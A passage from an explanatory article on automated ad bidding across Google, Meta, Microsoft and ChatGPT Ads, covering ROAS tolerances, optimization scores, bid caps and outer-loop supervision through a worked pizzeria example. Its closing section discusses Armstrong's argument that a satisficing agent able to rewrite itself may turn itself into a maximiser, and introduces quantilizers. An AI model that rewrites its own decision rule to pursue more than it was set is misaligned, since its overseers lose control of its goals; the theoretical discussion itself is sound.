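Exploration is meant to do better than that. Google says that lowering a target generally raises bids across all searches, while Exploration raises them only for particular groups. If Exploration added 50 orders at $12 each from late-night searches that the software had missed, the pizzeria would get 260 orders for $2,700. The pizzeria's return would be about 289%, well within the tolerance. So the feature's value depends on how many such searches the software has been missing.

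Google reports that campaigns using Exploration get 19% more conversions on average, and conversions from 18% more categories of search. These figures come from Google's internal data for March 11 to April 11, 2025, before the public announcement, so the campaigns presumably belonged to early testers. In *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* (2026), Google says that search campaigns using the feature reach 27% more unique converting users.

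None of these figures shows what the extra conversions cost. If the average return fell by 10% and the average value of a conversion stayed the same, 19% more conversions would require about 32% more spending, so each extra conversion would cost about 1.7 times the old average. If the campaign had been returning 200%, the extra spending would return only about 118%. That could suit a business whose new customers keep coming back, but a business that needs 200% to break even would lose money on the extra conversions. If returns fell by less than 10%, the extra conversions were cheaper.

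Google's other advice leaves the software free to spend. Google recommends against bid limits, and it turns Exploration off if the campaign becomes limited by its budget. It also discourages advertisers from raising their targets beforehand to offset the tolerance. Raising a 200% target to 222% and then allowing a 10% tolerance would bring the advertiser back to about 200%, with less room to explore.

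Rijo notes that the average target ROAS in Google's reports also includes the tolerance automatically, so a campaign that earns 180% appears to be exactly on target. An advertiser who still needs 200% has to compare the campaign's ROAS with that figure separately.

### Loosening the limits for a sale

Google's promotion mode lets advertisers loosen their ROAS target and raise their daily budget together, by scheduling both a ROAS tolerance and extra budget for a busy period. Google opened it to more advertisers in June 2026 as a beta for search and Performance Max campaigns. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads tests new promo-focused budget tools* described an earlier pilot as putting volume ahead of strict efficiency.

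The looser limits expire automatically, whereas an advertiser who lowers a target by hand for a sale may forget to raise it again. In PPC Land's *Promotion mode is here*, Marvin explains that advertisers first choose start and end dates 3 to 14 days apart. Advertisers can also combine the tolerance with a total campaign budget, which relaxes the return target while still capping spending.

Google already had seasonality adjustments, which temporarily change the conversion rate the software uses to set bids. PPC Land (2026) explains that promotion mode instead changes how much return the advertiser will accept. Suppose the pizzeria expects 7.5% of clicks to lead to orders during a football final, up from 5%. With a $10 target and a multiplier of 2.5, a seasonality adjustment raises its bid from $1.25 to about $1.88 a click, but its bid per expected order stays at $25. With promotion mode and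 a 10% tolerance, the average it can pay per order rises from $10 to $11.11. An advertiser who expects more customers but can't afford to pay more for each one needs a seasonality adjustment.

### Campaigns that choose more than the bid

In a Performance Max campaign, Google's software also decides where ads run, whom they reach and how to combine the advertiser's text and images. The advertiser can still set a target, and Google's guide encourages it to do so, but the target applies to the average cost across search, video and all other channels. If the pizzeria gets 100 orders from search at $4 each, the software can buy 60 more through video at $20 each and still meet a $10 target. A separate video campaign with a $10 target would not have bought those 60 orders at that price.

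Bid caps require a portfolio strategy, and Rijo reports that Performance Max campaigns cannot use portfolio bidding while running Exploration. In October 2025, Google added a way for developers to create app campaigns with no target.

TikTok, by contrast, spent early 2026 adding controls back to its automated Smart+ campaigns after advertisers complained about gaps in the original version, according to PPC Land.

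### Simplicity, data and revenue

Platforms often say that these changes make advertising simpler. Google gave that reason when it merged its strategies in 2021, as did Microsoft in 2025. But Google also said it separated them again to make them clearer, so these reasons don't explain why a platform would choose one set of options over the other.

Platforms probably let advertisers leave the cost target blank because it is simpler. A new advertiser may not know what conversions cost on a platform, and a target set too low can stop its ads from appearing at all. Advertisers can set a budget without knowing this, and the budget limits how much a beginner can lose.

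A volume strategy can also help a new campaign collect data. Meta says that each group of ads needs about 50 results a week before its software can optimise effectively. At $10 per result, that requires at least $500 a week. TikTok recommends a daily budget of ten times the average cost per conversion. A tight target can keep a campaign below these levels, so it makes sense to start without one and add it once the usual cost is clear. This doesn't justify leaving an established campaign without a target, and Meta recommends a cost cap in its guide for advertisers who know what they can afford.

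Platforms also earn more from a volume strategy whenever a target would leave part of the budget unspent. In the example with a $3,000 budget, the pizzeria pays $900 more. No platform gives revenue as a reason, but several of Google's features fit this explanation. Exploration loosens the target for campaigns that have money left to spend, and promotion mode can loosen both limits. However, an advertiser who wants to grow needs to loosen the same limits, so these features don't show whose interests Google had in mind.

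Google restored its target strategies to the main menu and encourages Performance Max advertisers to use them. Platforms would have little reason to promote targets if short-term revenue were their only motive, but targets may raise revenue in the long run if they make advertisers comfortable with larger budgets.

OpenAI added Target CPA and Target CPC to ChatGPT Ads on November 9, about three months after it made Maximize results the default. These targets will replace maximum bids, which OpenAI plans to retire on January 1, 2027 (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options*). Advertisers can now control their average cost, but once maximum bids are retired they will no longer be able to limit what they pay for any one click.

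## Scores and automatic recommendations that favour more spending

Defaults matter most when an advertiser sets up a campaign, but Google and Meta keep suggesting changes while it runs. They also give each account a score out of 100 that depends on how the advertiser responds to the suggestions. Many of Google's suggestions would raise a budget, loosen a target or enter a campaign in more auctions. Google says it tailors them to each advertiser's goals, but it infers those goals mainly from the bidding strategy, which doesn't show how much profit the advertiser makes on a conversion.

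### How Google's optimization score works

Google's *About optimization score* describes the optimization score as an estimate of how well an account "is set to perform". Google calculates it in real time from the account's settings and statistics, the available recommendations, and the advertiser's response to recent ones. Each recommendation shows how many percentage points it would add to the score, from less than 0.1 to 100.

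Suppose the pizzeria's account scores 80%, and Google recommends a larger budget, worth 13 points, and new images, worth 7. The score rises to 100% whether the pizzeria applies both recommendations or dismisses both, so a perfect score doesn't necessarily mean that an advertiser followed Google's suggestions. A dismissed recommendation can come back later.

*Does Optimization Score Affect Google Ads Performance*, by Hopkins, includes comments from Georgi Zayakov, a consultant at the agency Hutter Consult, who said that a larger budget can add thirteen points to the optimization score of some of his smallest accounts. Google's Ginny Marvin told Hopkins that the score doesn't influence the auction, so a low score doesn't make clicks more expensive.

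### Recommendations that loosen the limits

The table lists the main recommendations that affect a campaign's limits, with the conditions given in Google's *Types of recommendations*. The last column shows whether advertisers can let Google apply each one automatically.

| Recommendation | Effect | Google's condition | Automatic? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise your budgets | Allows more spending | The campaign missed at least 5% of its potential traffic last week | No |
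| Adjust your CPA targets | Allows a higher average cost | Conversions would rise by a larger percentage than the target | Yes |
| Adjust your ROAS targets | Allows a lower average return | Conversion value would rise by a larger percentage than the target falls | Yes |
| Bid more efficiently with Maximize conversions | Bids with no cost target | Simulations suggest the campaign would benefit | Yes |
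| Add broad match keywords | Enters auctions for a wider range of searches | The campaign uses Smart Bidding and could get more conversions within its targets | Yes |

The condition for raising a CPA target does not ensure that the extra conversions are worth buying. Suppose the pizzeria gets 200 orders at $10 each, and Google's simulation predicts 230 orders at a target of $11. Orders would rise by 15% and the target by 10%, so the change qualifies. But spending would rise from $2,000 to $2,530, so each of the 30 extra orders would cost $17.67. Since spending is the average cost times the number of conversions, a 1% rise in both raises spending by about 2%. The condition therefore allows extra conversions to cost up to about twice the target.

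Google's budget recommendations can cost advertisers more than they bring in. Search Engine Land's *Top Google Ads recommendations you should always ignore, use, or evaluate* describes a recommendation to spend $46,200 more a week to gain $35,600 in conversion value. Unless the new customers came back, the advertiser would lose over $10,000 a week before paying for the goods it sold. Search Engine Journal describes a recommendation to raise a daily budget from $75 to $690.

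Google's *RecommendationType*, a list for software developers, includes recommendations to raise a target CPA and to lower a target ROAS, but none to tighten either one. The tool that Google introduced for the August 2026 change does suggest tighter targets. Google also recommends repairs that need not raise spending, such as fixing conversion tracking and removing redundant keywords. It recommends adding a target to campaigns that have none, though it describes the benefit as more conversions at a similar cost while "staying unconstrained by budget".

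### Letting Google make the changes

Advertisers can choose which types of recommendation Google applies without asking each time. In the auto-apply settings, they can tick types individually or pick one of two preselected bundles. Google's *Making it easier to manage automatically applied recommendations* says the "Grow your business" bundle includes broad match and automated bidding. Unticking a type turns it off, and Google's *Manage auto-apply recommendations* explains how to find out who turned it on and when. This is useful because, as Cypress North's *How to Opt Out of Auto-Applied Recommendations in Google Ads* points out, a previous manager may have opted in without the current one knowing.

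Google's *About applying recommendations automatically* states that the feature won't increase a budget, but it can still increase spending by raising a target. With a budget of $3,000 and a target of $10 per order, the pizzeria spends only $2,100. If Google automatically raises the target to $12, the software can buy about 23 more orders at $30 each. Spending then rises by a third, to $2,800, which is still within the original budget.

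Google does not appear to have ever turned on automatic changes to targets or bidding strategies by default for everyone, but it did so for ad suggestions, which are new versions of an advertiser's ads. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads Auto Applied Recommendations* reports that these took effect after 14 days unless the advertiser opted out, which surprised some people. Google had also applied recommendations automatically in some accounts before it extended the feature to agencies' manager accounts, which caused confusion, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Can Auto Apply Recommendations & New Recommendations For Discovery Campaigns*. It is unclear how Google chose those accounts. Search Engine Land says Google seems to have promoted automatic changes less heavily more recently.

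### Budgets that campaigns are not supposed to reach

Google's broader advice is to keep the daily budget comfortably above what a campaign normally spends. It calls this demand-led budgeting. Google tells advertisers who adopt it that they shouldn't expect to spend the whole budget, and that the key is an accurate target. (Demand-led pacing, which Google introduced in 2026, is a separate feature that moves spending towards busy days within the existing monthly limit.)

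This is good advice if the target is right. With a $6 target, which suits an order worth $12, the pizzeria spends $900 a day whether its budget is $1,000 or $5,000. If a football final brings more orders that can be won cheaply, a larger budget lets the software buy them, while with a tight budget the pizzeria would miss profitable customers.

But only the target then limits spending, so a mistake in it costs more. Suppose the pizzeria has a target of $10 and a faulty website counts every second order twice. The software records a cost of $10 per order when the pizzeria is really paying $15. With a budget of $5,000, it buys 280 orders for $4,200. They are worth $3,360, so the pizzeria loses $840 a day. With a budget of $2,100, it would get 140 orders at the same average cost and lose half as much, $420 a day, until it found and fixed the mistake.

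Some advertisers also object in principle. Joey Bidner complained in October 2026 that Google was treating a limited budget as a sign of poor performance. Daniel Toledo of the gambling company evoke replied, "It seems budget is the new quality score." Rijo (2026) notes in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs* that nobody in the discussion posted data and that Google did not respond. The condition for "Raise your budgets" partly supports the complaint, because a campaign can qualify just by missing traffic, however profitable the campaign is.

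### What agencies gain

To display Google's Partner badge, an agency needs an optimization score of at least 70% across the accounts it manages. According to Google, the agency also needs $10,000 of ad spending over 90 days, and half of its account strategists must hold Google certifications.

Under an earlier version of the requirements, Google judged agencies on advertising revenue and growth. When it announced the switch to optimization scores, it said dismissed recommendations would not count, so agencies would have had to apply recommendations to get credit for them (Search Engine Roundtable, *SEMs Not Happy With New Google Partner Program Requirements*). Google then removed that statement and told agencies they didn't have to adopt every recommendation (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Clarifies New Partner Program Performance Requirements*). The new requirements took effect in 2022.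 An agency can now reach 70% by dismissing recommendations it disagrees with, so the badge puts little direct pressure on it to raise clients' budgets.

The incentive is stronger for Premier Partner status, which Google gives to the top 3% of participating companies in each country. The criteria include growth in clients' ad spending, total spending and the share of spending outside search. If an agency persuades the pizzeria to cut its target from $10 to $6, the pizzeria's profit more than doubles, but its spending falls by 57%, which counts against the agency. Google also considers how many clients an agency keeps, which gives the agency some reason to put the pizzeria's profit first.

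### Evidence that following recommendations helps

Google's own figures link higher scores to more conversions. Beauchamp (2019), in *Optimization score now includes Shopping campaigns*, reported that advertisers who raised their account's score by 10 points got 10% more conversions on average. The footnote cites only internal data on search campaigns. Google's *Optimize your ads account* later gave a median of 14%. These figures don't show what the extra conversions cost or how similar accounts did without the changes. An advertiser that raises its budget on Google's advice should get more conversions, even if they are too expensive.

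Fluency, a marketing automation company, studied 2 million account-days from August 2020 to November 2021. In accounts that raised their scores by at least 10 points, cost per conversion fell by a median of 12.7% and conversions rose by a median of 10.3%. This is some evidence that higher scores need not make conversions more expensive. However, only about a quarter of accounts gained 10 points within a month of applying their first recommendation, according to MediaPost's *Google's Optimization Score*, and the managers of those accounts may have been making other improvements at the same time. Fluency also sells software for applying recommendations in bulk.

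Hopkins, who works for Optmyzr, compared 17,380 accounts that spent between $500 and $1 million a month. Accounts scoring 90 or more had a ROAS 186% higher than those scoring below 70. But about 95% of the accounts had not accepted Google's recommendations, and 19% scored at least 90 without accepting any. The best results came from 333 accounts that accepted recommendations and scored 90 or more. Because this group is small and the recommendations advertisers most often accepted were repairs, such as adding missing images or text and fixing conflicting keywords, the study provides little evidence on whether raising a budget or loosening a target is worthwhile. Hopkins does not claim that higher scores caused the better results, and one practitioner who commented on the study thought that careful management probably explained both.

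Ivitskiy (2026), in *The Score-Rank Gap*, tested this idea on 6,071 campaigns in about 29 accounts, comparing campaigns within the same account, where the manager is usually the same. A campaign's rank by score was almost unrelated to its rank by performance, with a median correlation of 0.05 for the share of people who clicked and −0.05 for the share of clicks that led to conversions.

Ivitskiy runs an advertising consultancy that sells account reviews, so it benefits from a finding that Google's score is a poor guide. Half of the campaigns scored between 74.6% and 97.1%, which leaves little variation to measure. The study also didn't test cost per conversion or ROAS, the figures an advertiser would most want before spending more.

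Google suggests improving search ads whose "ad strength", a rating of their headlines and descriptions, is below "Good". *Google Favors High Ad Strength RSAs, But Lower-Rated Ads Convert Better* (Jarboe, 2026) reports Brad Geddes's analysis of more than 5,900 accounts. Ads with higher ratings appeared more often, but lower-rated ads in which the advertiser had fixed the position of some text often converted better.

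A controlled experiment would be more convincing than any of these comparisons. Think with Google describes one by Champ Study, which offers an online study programme. The company split users into two groups and tested recommendations about ads, bidding and keywords in three phases of three weeks each. But this case study, published by Google, covers only one advertiser and did not test a larger budget. No regulator, court or academic study appears to have examined whether following the recommendations improves advertisers' profits.

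### Meta's opportunity score

Meta's opportunity score also runs from 0 to 100. An account's score depends on how many of Meta's recommendations the advertiser implements, and Meta ranks the recommendations by their estimated effect on performance (Redding, 2025, *Unlock peak performance with new opportunity score features in the Marketing API*). RedTrack, an ad-tracking software company, says that dismissing a recommendation also changes the score.

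Meta tells developers that a higher score means better performance is more likely over time. Jon Loomer Digital is more cautious, saying that an account that applies every recommendation should score 100, but that this doesn't mean its campaigns are doing well. It still advises advertisers not to dismiss the score as a trick to make them spend more, because the point values come from Meta's models of what improves results. There seems to be no independent study of Meta's score comparable to those of Google's.

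### How well the recommendations fit an advertiser's goals

Google tells critics that recommendations are optional and that each one exists only if it serves the account's business objective. They are optional, and because dismissals count towards the score, advertisers can dismiss a recommendation without lowering it. Marvin also acknowledges that some recommendations won't be relevant, because advertisers know their own businesses best.

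The second part is weaker, because Google infers the objective from a bidding strategy. If a campaign has a target ROAS, Google assumes that the advertiser wants more conversion value at a similar return, and it may recommend reaching more people or making sure the budget isn't too small. An advertiser who wants the same sales for less money has no way to tell Google that. If a campaign doesn't use Smart Bidding, Google takes its goal from the Smart Bidding strategy it would recommend. An advertiser who deliberately chose manual bids therefore gets a score based partly on a strategy they turned down.

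The pizzeria would gain most by cutting its target from $10 to $6, but no recommendation type on Google's list for developers covers that change. The pizzeria may soon be able to test the lower target itself. In September 2026, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Ads Budget Or Bidding Targets For Search Campaigns Experiment* that Google had begun offering some advertisers an experiment that compares different budgets or targets in search campaigns.

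## Why some advertisers keep bid caps, cost caps and manual bids

The pizzeria could keep its $10 target and stop buying $20 orders by capping the software's bid at $10 per expected order. The software would then win only the 150 orders that cost $10 or less, for a total of $900. If each order is worth $12, the pizzeria's profit would be $900 with the cap and $420 without it.

### What each control limits

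| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bid cap | The bid in every auction | The cost per order, if the cap is per click |
| Cost cap | The average cost per result | The cost of any one result |
| Manual bid | The price of a click | How many clicks lead to an order |

A $10 cost cap would not stop the $20 orders, because with enough budget the software can still buy all 210 orders at an average of $10. Meta used to offer a "target cost" strategy but dropped it around the launch of Apple's iOS 14.5 and told advertisers to use the cost cap instead. Jon Loomer Digital lists the current setting as a "Cost Per Result Goal", which Meta tries to keep costs "around", so the cap now sounds more like a target.

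A manual bid limits the price of a click but not of an order. If the pizzeria will pay $12 for an order and expects 5% of clicks to lead to one, it bids $0.60 a click. If only 3% do, an order can cost up to $20. A click can also cost more than the stated maximum, because an advertiser's own bid adjustments can push the bid above it and Google multiplies hotel bids by the number of nights (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Max CPC*).

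Google and Microsoft also set their bid caps per click, so the caps are a crude way to limit the cost of an order. Suppose half of the pizzeria's clicks have a 2% chance of leading to an order and half have an 8% chance. At $25 per order, the software bids $0.50 for the first kind and $2.00 for the second. A $1 cap doesn't change the first bid but lowers the second to $1, or $12.50 per order, so it affects only the better clicks. If the campaign's average cost per order is then below its target, the software can raise its bid for the weaker clicks to as much as $1, or $50 per order.

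### What the platforms still offer

| Platform | Still available in December 2026 | Withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Manual bids on search; bid caps in portfolio strategies | Enhanced CPC on search and display; manual bids in Demand Gen |
| Microsoft | Bid caps in portfolios and in older campaigns that already had them | Bid caps in most new standalone campaigns |
| Meta | Bid cap, cost cap, minimum ROAS | Target cost |
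| Apple, App Store search | Targets | CPA cap |
| ChatGPT Ads | Targets; maximum bids until January 1, 2027 | |

Google applies bid caps under Target CPA only in search auctions. In the week of March 31, 2025, it ended Enhanced CPC, which adjusted an advertiser's manual bids, for search and display campaigns. According to Google's *Enhanced CPC (ECPC)*, campaigns whose owners had not chosen a replacement returned to plain manual bidding. Google's Demand Gen campaigns offer Target CPC instead of manual bids, and a single click can cost more than the target. Microsoft has kept Enhanced CPC for some campaigns, but it removed manual bids from new native image and feed campaigns in April 2024.

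Microsoft announced in August 2026 that it was withdrawing bid caps. Since October 1, advertisers have been unable to set a Max CPC, Microsoft's name for a cap on the bid per click, in new standalone campaigns that maximise clicks, conversions or conversion value, with or without a target. Campaigns that already had a cap keep it, but Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Advertising removes Max CPC from new standalone bidding campaigns* reports that an advertiser who removes one can't put it back. Rijo's *Microsoft says AI Max testers gained 8% more conversions* (2026) reports that advertisers who create campaigns through other software can add caps until January 12, 2027.

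Microsoft's *AI Max for Search and other product news for August 2026* (2026) argues that a cap gives the software conflicting instructions and makes advertisers miss their goals, even when the cap is above their average cost per click. This can happen because a cap above the average price can still lower the bid for the best clicks, as with the 2% and 8% clicks. Microsoft gives no figures for how much advertisers lose.

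According to the same announcement, Microsoft will still let budget-limited campaigns beat their targets, which Google had just stopped doing. With a $600 budget and a $10 target, the pizzeria should still get its 120 orders at $5 each on Microsoft, if prices there are the same. Losing the cap is therefore less serious for advertisers with tight budgets.

In *Bid controls shrink as ad measurement breaks*, Rijo (2026) counts four companies that removed or narrowed a control over maximum prices in the week of August 17. Among them, OpenAI preselected automated bidding but still let advertisers set a maximum bid, and Google changed how its software treats a target. Google says its change did not affect manual bidding.

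A bid cap could also recover some of the orders that the pizzeria lost in August. If Google's software skips auctions at random to stay within the $600 budget, a cap of $10 per order would let it enter two thirds of the auctions and get 100 orders at $6 each, instead of 60 at $10 each. But a cap per click would only approximate this result, and Vallaeys reports that Google advises against adding bid limits just because of the change.

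### Who still uses them

Adalysis' *What's the most popular Google Ads bid strategy?* (2025) covers 16,825 search campaigns over three months of 2025. Advertisers used manual bidding in 9% of campaigns that had conversions and did not target searches for the advertiser's own brand, and in 13% of more than 1,500 campaigns that had no conversions in 90 days. Among brand campaigns, 80% used a target CPA or target ROAS.

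These are shares of campaigns, not of spending. Adalysis sells software for managing search ads, so its data may include more hands-on advertisers than usual. In some of the campaigns that Google labels manual, the advertiser's own software sets the bids, though Adalysis doubts that these make up most of the 9%.

Hopkins found in *The Impact of Bidding Strategies on Google Ads Performance* that most advertisers in a sample of 14,584 accounts did not use bid caps. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2020 that 90–100% of UK advertisers on Facebook used the default automated bidding, which did not let them set a maximum bid. More recent figures for Meta do not appear to be public.

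### Tests against automated bidding

Hopkins found no clear winner among manual bidding, bidding for clicks and bidding for conversions. Manual bidding had the third-highest ROAS but did worse on cost per conversion. Bid caps had no consistent effect, although strategies that aim for ROAS seemed to benefit most from them. Hopkins then worked for Optmyzr, which sells bidding tools, and is now Microsoft's liaison to advertisers. The comparison was not an experiment, and advertisers who choose manual bids or caps may differ in skill, budget and type of business from those who don't.

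Comparing manual bidding with an automated system can mislead if the system changes more than the bids. *AiAds* (2019) describes a Baidu system that replaced manual keyword bids with a target CPA. The system also found searches beyond the advertisers' keywords and assembled the ads, so any advantage over manual bidding could come from those changes rather than from the bidding.

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, tested Maximize conversions against manual bids and reported that one campaign got 94% more conversions for 17% less money. That would lower the cost per conversion by about 57%, but Seer says it fell by 95%, so at least one of its numbers must be wrong or cover a different period.

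A case study on Think with Google describes a better-controlled test. The car rental company Holiday Autos split its UK traffic in half for a quarter and gave Google's Target ROAS and an outside bidding tool equal budgets and targets. Google's software performed better, but both sides were automated, so the result is weak evidence about manual bids. Google also chose which case to publish.

In late 2019, the agency Inflow split a shop's search campaigns equally between manual bids and a target ROAS for three weeks (Inflow, 2020). The manual half had more revenue and a higher ROAS in Google Analytics, which measures activity on the shop's website, but the automated half had more conversions and a higher ROAS in Google Ads' own reports.

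Just before the test, Inflow had changed how Google Ads credited sales, and the software was bidding towards the new count. Inflow concluded that manual bidding had won after excluding phones, where its own bids had been very low and had done badly. The advertiser would have done better with the software's bids on phones, and Inflow later set up a separate campaign for phones. The test covered one shop for three weeks, and Inflow earns money by managing bids.

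Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025) draws on 640 experiments that measured the additional results of Meta ads. On average, Meta's automated Advantage+ campaigns did 9% better than manual ones halfway through the experiments, but 12% worse by the end. A short test could therefore favour the wrong option. Advertisers set up the manual campaigns themselves, but the bidding may still have been automated.

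None of these experiments isolates the effect of a bid cap. An advertiser could measure it by applying a cap to half of a campaign's traffic and comparing profit between the two halves. Microsoft encourages advertisers to test removing their caps. On its platform, a separate experiment is safer because an advertiser who removes a cap from the original campaign cannot restore it.

### Reasons to keep a cap, and what it costs

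A cap per click is most useful when something else has gone wrong. If the pizzeria's faulty website counts every order twice, the software estimates that 10% of clicks lead to orders instead of 5%, and bids $2.50 a click instead of $1.25. A cap of $1.25 would prevent this overbidding because it does not depend on the conversion count. A target wouldn't prevent it, since the software compares the target with the same faulty count.

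A cap also helps when one click can use up much of the budget. Hopkins recommends keeping bids to 10% of the daily budget or less, which allows for at least ten clicks. Without a cap, a law firm with $100 a day could spend it all on two $50 clicks. If the firm knows its margin and how often clicks become clients, it can also work out the most a click is worth and cap its bids at that amount.

Other advertisers distrust bidding software run by the platform that sells the ads. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for bidding software, describes a platform's goal as maximising its own revenue as well as advertisers' conversions. PPC Land reported that before the August change, Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce complained that Google's sales representatives had used it to push larger budgets. Platform bidding can also have effects outside the auction. *Automated Targeted Bidding for Sponsored Ads on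 E-Commerce Platforms* models sellers on a site such as Amazon and finds that platform bidding may lead them to raise product prices, so it need not increase the share of clicks that become sales.

An advertiser has a better reason to use a cap if it distrusts the bidding software than if it distrusts the auction. In Mehta and Perlroth's model, a platform that knows an advertiser's maximum bid can raise the reserve price to match it, so an advertiser who distrusts the auction prefers to set a target. But the software in the model always pursues the target faithfully. An advertiser who doubts that its own software does so can use a cap to limit its losses.

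Low conversion counts are a weaker reason for manual bidding than they seem, because three orders a month give both software and people little to learn from. Sarah Stemen, a consultant quoted in Hopkins's study, describes an old rule of lowering a keyword's bid after 100 clicks with no conversion. If 2% of clicks lead to conversions, about one keyword in eight would have no conversions after 100 clicks by chance. Hopkins found that manual bidding also did better with at least 50 conversions a month. Google now says that advertisers can start using Target CPA with no conversion history.

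Manual bidders also give up information about each search. Suppose the pizzeria values an order at $12 and bids $0.60 for every click, whether the chance of an order is 2% or 8%. When the price is $0.50, it wins both kinds of click and pays $25 per order for the weaker ones. When the price is $0.80, it loses both, even though the better clicks would cost only $10 per order. Software that could tell the clicks apart would bid $0.24 and $0.96 and avoid both mistakes. Google says that some signals and combinations of signals are available only to its own bidding software, so part of the manual bidder's disadvantage results from Google's decision to restrict them.

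A well-set cap or manual bid should also reduce volume. The pizzeria gives up 60 of its 210 orders because those 60 would cost $20 each, which is a mistake if those customers would come back often enough to justify that cost.

### Supervising the bidder from outside

Many advertisers let the platform set bids and use their own scripts or outside tools to adjust the target. Vallaeys calls this "automation layering". The platform's bidding is an inner loop, and the scripts or tools form an outer loop that tracks profit, lead quality and spending, and changes the target or budget. Vallaeys's company sells tools for the outer loop, but the approach doesn't require any particular product.

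For the pizzeria, a simple outer loop would lower the target in steps and calculate the cost of the orders it gives up each time:

| Target | Orders | Spend | Cost of each order given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 210 | $2,100 | |
| $8 | 175 | $1,400 | $20 |
| $6 | 150 | $900 | $20 |
| $5 | 120 | $600 | $10 |

An order is worth $12, so the first two cuts raise profit and the third lowers it. The script goes back to $6, the best target for this market, without any data on auction prices. If prices change, it can search again.

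A different outer loop could restore what budget-limited advertisers lost in August. For a campaign with a $600 budget, the script starts the target at $5. It raises the target when the campaign leaves money unspent and lowers it when the budget runs out early, but never sets it above $10. If the cheapest 100 orders rise to $6 each, the script raises the target to $6 and the campaign gets all 100 for $600.

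Both loops are slower than the software they supervise. Vallaeys advises waiting one or two full conversion cycles before judging a change, which can take weeks. A script that reacts sooner may be responding to late conversions or chance. The outer loop also needs data the platform lacks, such as refunds or which leads became customers, because otherwise it repeats any errors in the platform's conversion count.

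AI assistants are starting to do some of this monitoring. Microsoft now lets advertisers connect their accounts to assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, which can audit campaigns and suggest changes. The access is read-only, so a person still has to change the target. In a survey of 500 marketing professionals that Rijo describes, 91% used AI tools but only 6% acted on what the tools recommended.

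## Whether these bidders are satisficers or constrained maximisers

With a $10 target and plenty of money, the pizzeria's bidder could stop after 150 orders at an average of $6, having met its target with $600 of permitted spending left. An agent's behaviour at this point shows what kind of agent it is. A satisficer stops because the result is good enough. A constrained maximiser uses the $600 to get more orders. A set-point follower treats the $6 average as an error and moves it back towards $10, just as it would bring down an average of $14.

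The definitions can be made exact. Suppose the advertiser states a target T for the average cost and a budget B.

- A satisficer also has a number of orders, n, that counts as enough. It accepts any plan that brings at least n orders within T and B, and does not look for a better one.
- A constrained maximiser chooses the plan with the most orders among those that cost at most T on average and at most B in total.
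- A set-point follower chooses a plan whose average cost is as close to T as possible. If several are equally close, assume it takes the one with the most orders that B allows.

The $600 test distinguishes the satisficer from the other two, but it can't distinguish the maximiser from the set-point follower, because both would buy the 60 orders at $20 each and finish with an average of exactly $10. A test can distinguish those two only if the budget runs out before the average reaches $10.

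### What counts as enough

The idea of satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon, whose *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes someone selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. A rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon points out that the offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. People also rarely have the information or computing power to find the best option. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) review later research in *Satisficing* and identify two parts to the idea: an aspiration level, which is the least the agent will accept, and a search for something that meets it.

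A satisficer can stop searching and still keep acting. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the standard definition, in which the agent explores until it finds an action above its aspiration level, then keeps choosing it. A satisficing bidder that found 150 orders a day sufficient could go on bidding $10 per order for years. If the cheapest 100 orders then fell from $4 to $2, it would keep the savings, whereas a constrained maximiser with a $10 target would raise its bid and buy 220 orders.

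*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) analyses a learning rule in which reaching the aspiration level changes behaviour. The rule scores each option by subtracting the aspiration level from the option's average result, then multiplying by the option's share of past trials. Suppose the pizzeria has shown ad A in 80% of trials, with 4% of clicks leading to orders, and ad B in 20%, with 3%. If it aspires to 5%, A scores −0.8 and B scores −0.4, so it tries B, the less familiar ad. If it aspires to 2%, A scores 1.6 and B scores 0.2, so it stays with A.

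A target CPA limits the cost per order but does not set how many orders are enough. Simon's paper offers a closely matching comparison from linear programming, where a feasible plan keeps within the stated limits and an optimal plan is the best of the feasible ones. Simon suggests replacing "as much as possible" with a minimum pay-off, which becomes one more limit, so any plan that meets all the limits will do.

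An autobidder with a budget and a target has no minimum number of orders to reach. If it only had to stay within those two limits, it could buy nothing, since spending nothing breaks neither. It buys orders because it is instructed to get as many as possible.

The test works only while the aspiration level stays the same. Simon expected aspirations to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find, so a satisficer observed for several months could look much like a maximiser.

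### Why a satisficer might use a maximiser

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that satisficing gives less protection than it seems to. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected value, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so replacing a satisficer with a maximiser never lowers the expected result. If an agent can rewrite itself easily, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way for it to meet its threshold.

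This shows only that a satisficer has no objection to becoming a maximiser, not that it would prefer to. One of Armstrong's readers gave a case in which it would. Sally is satisfied with an expected nine paperclips. In a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would wait for the ten and expect nine, so she can reach her aspiration only by changing how she decides.

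Other readers objected to the definition. Suppose an agent has one chance in a hundred of getting 1,000 paperclips. The expected number is ten, which satisfies an agent that needs an expected nine. An agent that values only the first nine paperclips would expect a value of just 0.09 and refuse the gamble. Armstrong accepted that this second agent wouldn't need to become a maximiser, but pointed out that it already is one, since it maximises a quantity with an upper limit.

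An autobidder that only sets a multiplier cannot rewrite itself, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. The argument applies better to the advertiser. A pizzeria owner who would be happy with 100 orders a day can get them by setting a Target CPA of $10, but the software then buys 210 orders for $2,100, even though 100 were available for $400.

### Designs that are meant to hold back

Jessica Taylor, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a more precise form of satisficing. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected value, and picks one at random from the top few per cent (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

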